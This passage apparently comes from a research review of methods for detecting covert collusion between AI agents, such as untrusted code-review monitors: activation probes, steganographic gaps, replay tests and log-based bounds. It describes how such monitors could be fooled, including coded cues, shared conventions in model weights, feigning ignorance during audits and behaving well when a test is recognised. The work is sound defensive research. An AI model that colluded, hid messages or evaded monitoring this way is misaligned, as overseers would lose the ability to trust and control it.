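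The AUROC fell less in three repetitions, though the drop was still large. Without the instruction, it was 0.75 on code review, and on the committee task it was 0.77 for Qwen3-32B and 0.80 for Mistral-Small-24B. Only the code-review result fully confirmed the original finding by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

Removing the instruction also gives the probe a kind of input that was absent from its training data, which alone could lower its score. But other evidence suggests that the probe responds at least partly to the instruction itself. It flagged 59% of episodes in which agents received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the chosen option, compared with 90% of episodes in which the colluders acted on it. When the researchers ran the probe during the discussion, it usually flagged collusion in the same round that the instruction arrived.

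Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, but their defences are incomplete. They kept the instruction out of the prompt for the final vote and varied the wording between cases. The instruction was still in each colluder's system prompt, the background text that a model reads before anything else, so it could affect the activations at every later token. They also checked that a probe couldn't separate two random groups of honest agents, but neither group had received a secret instruction, so the check couldn't show whether the probe reacts to one. Finally, they argue that transfer to new tasks is evidence against a mere reaction to the prompt. But a probe that detects a secret instruction to conspire would also transfer from committees to blackjack, because the colluders in both had such an instruction.

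Such a probe is still useful if an outsider slips an instruction into an agent's input, where the overseers might not see it. It would not detect a sender and monitor that collude without being told to, unless this produces the same internal state as instructed collusion.

**The text contains little evidence of collusion.** Studies often report that probes beat detectors that use only the conversation. But in 57% of attempts on the committee task, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built the best detector they could from every agent's public position in every round, and it caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. The same kind of detector caught 36% on code review. The probe's lead therefore comes largely from information that isn't in the text, and doesn't show that text detectors make poor use of the text.

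If a sender and monitor collude through a cue in the code, the text contains some evidence of the cue, but the monitor's decision to act on it may leave none. A detector reading the same text could therefore miss the collusion, however capable it is.

### Free decisions and goals in the weights

Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether a probe can detect more than the instruction. In one experiment, every agent received the same invitation to collude and could accept or refuse. By their broader definition, 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused. A probe that learned to separate these groups could not rely on the instruction, because both groups had received it.

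The table compares this probe with the one trained on instructed colluders. Each figure is an AUROC.

| Comparison | Trained on instructed colluders | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, instruction present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents free to choose: joined or refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The probe trained on free choices had never seen the sentence that told refusers they had decided against colluding, yet it could tell refusers from colluders, so the activations contain some information about the decision itself. But the probe would make a poor alarm. It caught 19% of the collusion attempts in the committee task at a 1% false alarm rate, and 45% after the researchers trained it on more examples of innocent behaviour. Training on more agents who had joined in the collusion didn't help. Its worst false alarms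 were honest agents who coordinated in private, which suggests that it partly detects agreement with a partner rather than an intention to deceive.

In the experiment most relevant to an untrusted monitor, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction to collude. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on what colluders had written, without showing it the instruction they had received, and another copy on the replies of honest coordinators. Both copies then took part in new committee cases with the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the copy trained on colluders voted for the chosen option 96% of the time, while the honest copy and the original model never did.

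The probe trained on instructed colluders distinguished this copy from the honest one with an AUROC of 0.995, although its training data included no agents whose goal came from training. The probe trained on free choices reached 0.93. The AUROCs were only slightly lower, at 0.991 and 0.89 respectively, on messages written before any of the colluders had publicly argued for the chosen option. The researchers had registered the test and its success criterion before training either copy.

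This is the best evidence so far that a probe could detect collusion that comes from a model's weights, as in the copies that Rivera and colleagues trained. However, the collusive copy had learned from colluders' replies, so the probe may be responding to traces of their style rather than to a goal. When Mohsin and Rahman also excluded everything written after the first private message in favour of the chosen option, the probe trained on free choices fell to 0.67, with an uncertainty range that includes chance. The other probe stayed at 0.97, but only 133 messages from the collusive copies remained. The test used ten committee cases and no code review, so it doesn't show whether the probes would work on another kind of task.

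Changing the agents' activations gave some evidence that the probe had found more than a reaction to text. Erasing the probe's direction while colluders wrote their messages reduced their success rate from 41% to 26%, whereas the rate was 43% when a random direction was erased. However, adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the direction represents a collusive goal the agent holds and hasn't refused, wherever the goal came from, but they haven't tested this interpretation directly.

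If the agents in Shi's game had no collusive goal, that would explain why the probe scored no better than guessing on them but recognised the fine-tuned copy. The tests also differ in that the fine-tuned copy sat on the same kind of committee as the agents the probe was trained on, whereas Shi's game was a different task.

### Alarm thresholds on new tasks and wordings

Even if a detector ranks work equally well on a new task, its old alarm threshold may not suit that task. Suppose every score, for honest and collusive work alike, is one point higher on the new task. The order is the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but honest work that would have scored just below the threshold now sets off the alarm.

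Mohsin and Rahman trained their probe on either the committee task or code review, then tested it unchanged on the other. The AUROC was 0.994 from committees to code review and 0.966 in the other direction. The thresholds transferred less well, as the table shows. Its last two rows come from the experiment with fine-tuned copies, where the agents had a private channel but no secret instruction.

| Where the threshold came from | Where the researchers applied it | False alarms expected | False alarms found |
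|---|---|---|---|
| Committees | Code review | 1% | 2.5% |
| Code review | Committees | 1% | 4.0% |
| Instructed agents | Honest fine-tuned copy | 1% | 21% |
| Instructed agents | Original model, no instruction | 1% | 28% |

For the company that puts 10,000 good submissions a day through its detector, a false alarm rate of 2.5% means 250 false alarms a day instead of 100, and a rate of 28% means 2,800. The last two rows involved the same kind of committee as the original threshold, so changing how the agents worked together was enough to make the alarm nearly useless.

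The probe trained on free choices had the opposite problem. It raised no false alarms on the honest copy or the original model, but it caught only 14% of the runs with the collusive copy. It gave that copy higher suspicion scores, but most were still below the threshold.

Rewording the prompts also shifted the probe's scores. Mohsin and Rahman wrote each instruction in five ways and always tested the probe on a wording it hadn't seen. Honest agents with extra instructions scored higher than expected, and a threshold set in the usual way no longer kept false alarms to the intended rate. A company that rewrote the instructions for its coding agents could face the same problem even if the model and the task stayed the same.

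Setting the threshold on a wording that the probe hadn't trained on solved most of this problem. The false-alarm rate was then 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%, and recall was 86% at the 1% target. Scores can also shift downwards, as they did when the researchers told the agents about the detector. Resetting the threshold then recovered much of the lost recall.

The transfer between committees and code review was also easier than many real cases would be. Both tasks had the same structure of public rounds, private messages and a final vote, and one person wrote all the code-review cases and all the wordings. The probe mostly detected the instruction, so the high AUROCs mainly show that it could detect similar instructions in another setting.

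A company can reset the threshold on a new task using only honest work from that task, without any examples of collusion. But it may not know which work is honest. A few collusive submissions in the sample would make little difference. But if 5% of the sample were collusive and had the highest scores, a threshold set to flag 1% of the sample would catch only one in five of them.

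## How to measure collusion in a new kind of task

Before overseers can trust a trained detector on a new kind of task, they need honest work from that task to reset the detector's alarm threshold, and they may also need known cases of collusion. Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that requires neither. Overseers can give the same message to two equally able readers, only one of whom knows the code, and compare the decisions they make with it. If the message hides something useful, the reader who knows the code should decide better, even if the message looks ordinary.

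### Usable information and the steganographic gap

The measure starts from a question with a right answer, Y, and a way to score replies, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A reader always sees some background, X, and sometimes also the message, Z. Let U(Y|X) be the best average score that this kind of reader can reach from the background alone, and U(Y|X,Z) the best it can reach with the message as well. The usable information in the message is the improvement:

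I = U(Y|X,Z) − U(Y|X)

Unlike entropy, usable information depends on the reader. A page of French has none for a reader who knows only English. Usable information can't be negative, because a reader can always ignore the message.

Anwar and colleagues work it out for two readers. The receiver is the model that may know the code. The comparison reader, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. The steganographic gap is the difference between them, and dividing it by the receiver's usable information gives a normalised version:

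Δ = I(receiver) − I(comparison reader)

Normalised gap = Δ / I(receiver)

Suppose overseers take a set of flawed code changes, half of them planted as tests and half sabotaged by the sender, and ask both readers which are which. Without seeing the code, both can only guess, and they score 50%. With the code, the receiver scores 80% and the comparison reader 55%. The code is worth 30 points to the receiver and 5 to the comparison reader, so the gap is 25 points, or 25/30 = 0.83 when normalised. Five-sixths of what the receiver learns from the code is out of the other reader's reach. (The overseers have to know the right answers, so they can run this test only on sabotage they have caught or staged.)

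This approach works even for a cue as short as "let this pass", because the gap depends on how much the hidden information helps, not on how many bits it takes up. Unlike the older definitions of steganography, it also doesn't require a known distribution of honest work. But the normalised gap can mislead on its own. If the code raised the receiver's score from 50% to 52% and did nothing for the comparison reader, the normalised gap would be 1, even though the two-point difference might be chance.

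### Experiments with ciphers and code words

Current models are not yet good at hiding messages, so Anwar and colleagues simulated it. In one experiment, the open model Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The receiver then answered each problem after reading the plain reasoning, while a copy of the same model read a version with a varying share of the words in a simple cipher. The plain reasoning raised the receiver's score from 32% to 91%. The gap between the two readers was −1 point with no words in cipher, 24 points with half of them and 59 points with all of them, when the copy gained nothing from the reasoning. Because the researchers deliberately created the difference between the readers, this shows only that the measure responds as it should.

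Another experiment used small models trained to keep track of coin flips in code words. One model used four code words, one used two of those four, and one used none. With the four-word model as receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the comparison reader knew no code words and 0.29 when it knew two. With the two-word model as receiver and the model without code words as comparison reader, the gap was 0.70. In the last two cases, the comparison reader lacked exactly two of the receiver's code words, so the number of missing words predicts the gap poorly. Letting the comparison reader reason for longer also narrowed the gap, because it worked out the code words more often.

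In the experiment closest to code review, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs with a backdoor, a flaw that only a secret input triggers. The audit tested whether a model could name that input from the reasoning. After 5,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model could do so from its own reasoning 87% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary GPT-4.1 and 30% for the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty reply, and the researchers suspect that its safety training makes it decline coded text. Its normalised gap of 0.65 therefore partly measures refusals. After 6,000 examples, the normalised gap for GPT-5 rose to 1.00, but the plain gap fell from 56 points to 24 because the fine-tuned model succeeded only 24% of the time.

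GPT-4.1's high score makes it hard to choose a comparison reader for an audit of a copy of the sender. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share habits that help them read each other's ciphers. If two copies share a convention through their weights, a third copy would be a well-matched comparison reader, but it would share the convention too, so the gap would disappear. A model from another developer probably wouldn't share it, but might differ in ability or willingness.

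A signal that anyone can read also produces no positive gap. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a favourable tone for applicants of one nationality and an unfavourable one for applicants of the other. Both the trained model and the original model could predict 88% of the decisions from the summaries. The normalised gap was −1.00 because the original model started from a lower score and so gained twice as much. By this definition the summaries contained no steganography, but an untrusted monitor could still use such an open cue to decide what to approve.

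### Why a gap of zero leaves other tasks untested

Anwar and colleagues asked two questions about the same texts to show how much the gap depends on the question. They asked for the answer to the original problem, and they asked whether the text contained a remark about being tested, which they had added to about half of the texts. Their cipher scrambled words but left digits alone. The table gives the gap in percentage points with every word in cipher.

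| Source of the problems | Answer to the problem | Remark about being tested |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.7 | 44.8 |
| Harder questions, mostly in mathematics and science | 2.5 | 37.1 |

An auditor who asked only for the answers would have concluded that the comparison reader missed almost nothing.

They also prove that no finite list of questions is enough, because for any such list, some message has a gap of zero on every listed question and a positive gap on another question. In the proof, this message is a random bit, unrelated to all the listed answers and encrypted with a key that only the receiver has. The bit doesn't help either reader answer the listed questions. But the receiver is always right when asked for the bit itself, while the comparison reader is right half the time, so the gap on that question is 50 points.

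The theorem is less damaging than it sounds when overseers know what harm they fear. A hidden bit escapes detection only if it is useless for answering every question on the list, and each added question leaves fewer messages that can escape. If the list includes "which of these flaws did the sender write?", a bit that escapes can't help the monitor tell sabotage from a test in that setting. But the question changes with the kind of task. A gap of zero on sabotaged functions applies only to the messages and answers in that test, and a test of biased experiment plans shares neither.

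A related theorem shows that a hidden bit can be worthless in the audit but valuable in use if the audit leaves out a fact the receiver needs to interpret it. For example, overseers who test a monitor on isolated functions may leave out the project history that it normally sees.

The comparison reader's ability can distort the result in either direction. When the researchers used the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as the comparison reader on the school mathematics problems, plain reasoning raised its score from 15% to 93%. This was a bigger gain than the receiver's, so the gap was −19 points. The gap was still slightly negative with a quarter of the words in cipher, so a weak comparison reader can hide a real code. A reader too weak to use even plain text causes the opposite error, a positive gap when nothing is hidden. An unfamiliar writing style can also inflate the gap. In the loan experiments on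 paraphrasing, the original summaries gave gaps of 27 to 52 points for all six hidden signals, but one of the largest gaps shrank after the comparison reader rewrote each summary in its own style, which raised the reader's score from 48% to 65%. Two models with similar ability on computer code may differ on charts, so overseers have to compare their abilities again for each kind of task.

Finally, the measurement works only if the receiver shows what it knows while the overseers are watching. It could instead wait until after the audit to act on a message, or pretend not to understand it. Anwar and colleagues argue that pretending is hard, because a receiver that ignored the message completely would stand out, and to blend in it would have to match a comparison reader whose ability it doesn't know. This argument is weak for a one-bit cue. When the question is who wrote a flaw, an honest reader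 does little better than guessing, so a colluding monitor can hide its knowledge by guessing.

### Replaying the monitor's own decisions

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, avoids the audit question by measuring what an agent does in its normal job. The test takes a logged prompt, rewords the message in it without changing the meaning, and checks how far the agent's action changes. It then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that has the same public information but none of the agent's private instructions or notes. If p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after rewording, the change is

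TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Suppose a monitor approves a flawed code change 90% of the time as the sender wrote it, but 30% of the time after someone renames the variables. Approvals fall by 0.6 and rejections rise by 0.6, so the monitor's shift is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider's approvals fall from 30% to 25%, its shift is 0.05, and the difference of 0.55 suggests that the monitor was responding to something in the names.

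Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all based on the same DeepSeek model. In some markets, two of the sellers had private instructions explaining a code in the wording of one seller's messages. Each kind of market had ten runs, and each row of the table comes from 40 replayed decisions.

| Market | Partner's change minus outsider's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
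| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Shared reward, no code | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code, with a matching open statement | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code, with a contradictory open statement | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

Reading the messages worked much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 found collusion in none of the 50 markets when it saw only the messages of the seller that sent the code. When it saw every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion.

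The result is clear, but the conditions were favourable. A script wrote the coded messages, the partner had instructions to follow the code, and neither colluder knew about the test. Rewording can't reveal a code that lies in the meaning of a message. The outsider also has the same weights as the partner, so a convention stored in the weights would affect both and shrink the difference between them. Copies cause the same problem for the steganographic gap. Like standardising, the method suits code review better than experiment plans.

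### Detecting collusion from logs alone

Replaying decisions requires control of the monitor. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designs a method for overseers who have only logs, for example because other companies run some of the agents. It combines five kinds of evidence into one suspicion score:

- whether an agent's output predicts the outcome across many runs
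- whether the results depend on which agent did what, tested by shuffling their identities
- how far the wording departs from normal wording in that context
- the timing of messages and actions
- the order and content of the agents' tool calls

The method sets the false-alarm rate by scoring control episodes that contain no collusion and choosing a threshold that only the chosen share of them, 1% or 0.1%, exceeds. The controls have to resemble the honest work the detector will see. Mohsin and Rahman reused thresholds across tasks, and their results show how easily this requirement can fail to be met.

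Ghanem's design trains and tests on different encodings, and it includes an adversary that keeps changing its code to lower the detector's score. This would be a demanding test of unfamiliar encodings, but Ghanem has not reported results. The paper labels every number in its results tables as a placeholder for future measurements. Ghanem expects code review to be the hardest of three planned settings, because models have so much freedom in how they write comments and tool calls.

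What Ghanem does prove is a ceiling on any detector that only observes. If α is the false-alarm rate and D is the relative entropy between honest and collusive logs, measured with natural logarithms, then

Share of collusion caught ≤ α + √(D/2)

For the sender that doubles the frequency of a rare combination of choices, from one change in 1,000 to two, D for that combination is about 0.0003 per change, or 0.03 over 100 independent changes. With a 1% false alarm rate, a detector that tracked only how often the combination appeared could catch at most about 13% of such senders from 100 changes. Over 10,000 changes, D is about 3 and the ceiling is above 100%, so it no longer limits how many senders the detector could catch.

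Overseers who run the monitor themselves can avoid this limit. They can edit a change and see whether the monitor's verdict differs, rather than wait for evidence to accumulate in the logs.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that overseers test a monitor on 300 flawed changes and find no collusion. If the monitor colludes on a share p of such changes, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

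p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this is 0.99%. It is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical researchers use the rule for complications that haven't occurred yet. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes more than 2,995. A monitor that colluded on one flawed change in 1,000 would have a 74% chance of passing the 300-trial test.

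The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the test catches every case of collusion, that the monitor behaves as it would in use, and that the trials come from the same source as the real work. The table shows what 300 clean trials prove when only one assumption fails.

| What is different | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% |
| The test catches only 45% of collusion | 2.2% |
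| The monitor recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in them | 10% |
| Only 30 of the trials are experiment plans, and the claim is about plans | 9.5% |
| The trials are 30 runs on each of ten changes, and all runs on a change turn out alike | 26% |

The last row is an extreme case, but repeated runs are common. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined low or zero counts that AI developers had published. One came from repeated runs of a single task, and others came from tests that allowed up to 30 attempts per task. The paper concludes that such counts can't simply be treated as results from independent trials.

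A test's catch rate is also easy to misjudge. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash went from last to first in its rate of confirmed hidden messages after the researchers extended their checking program to recognise more patterns, even though the texts had not changed.

Evaluators can estimate the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure, but only within one source of work. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bases this estimate on the number of kinds seen exactly once so far. If six kinds had each appeared once in 300 sessions, a rough estimate would be 6/300, or 2%. The paper tests its method by drawing sessions at random from a fixed collection of 4,961 coding sessions, so its guarantee covers only further draws from that collection.

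### What a claim about a new task family needs

Suppose that overseers sort all work into kinds. Let kind k make up a share pₖ of the tested work and qₖ of the new work, and let cₖ be the chance that the monitor colludes on sabotage of that kind. If cₖ is the same in both settings, then

new rate = Σ qₖcₖ ≤ w × Σ pₖcₖ = w × tested rate

where w is the largest value of qₖ/pₖ. If no kind is more than five times as common in the new work as in the test, a limit of 1% on the tested rate becomes a limit of 5% on the new one. But if the new work includes a kind that the test never contained, pₖ is zero and there is no limit at all. A test made up entirely of code contains no experiment plans, so 300 clean code reviews put no statistical limit on collusion over experiment plans.

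Any confidence about the new family must then come from knowing why the models didn't collude on the old one. Overseers can investigate this by repeating the test with a code that they supply to both models. If the monitor still can't use the code, the work probably leaves too little room for a signal, or standardising has removed it. This result should carry over to work that leaves equally little room. If the monitor can use the code but showed no sign of collusion without it, the work does leave room for a signal, and the models lacked either a shared code or a reason to collude. This result may not carry over, because the models might find a code or a reason in the new family.

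The same exercise shows whether the test works at all. Denamganaï ran such checks before interpreting any results, requiring among other things that the partner follow the supplied code at least 70% of the time. For a new task family, a claim that collusion is rare would need:

- independent trials from that family, with the context the monitor will have in use
- a supplied code in that family's work, to measure how much collusion the test catches
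- a comparison reader that gains as much as the monitor from ordinary work of that kind
- an alarm threshold set on honest work from that family
- evidence that the monitor doesn't behave differently when it suspects a test

More trials are needed when the test misses some collusion or the claim covers several task families. Ruling out a collusion rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean trials with a perfect test, but about 665 with a test that catches 45% of collusion. A company that wanted 95% confidence in three task families at once could divide the permitted 5% error equally among them, and would then need 408 clean trials in each, even with a perfect test.
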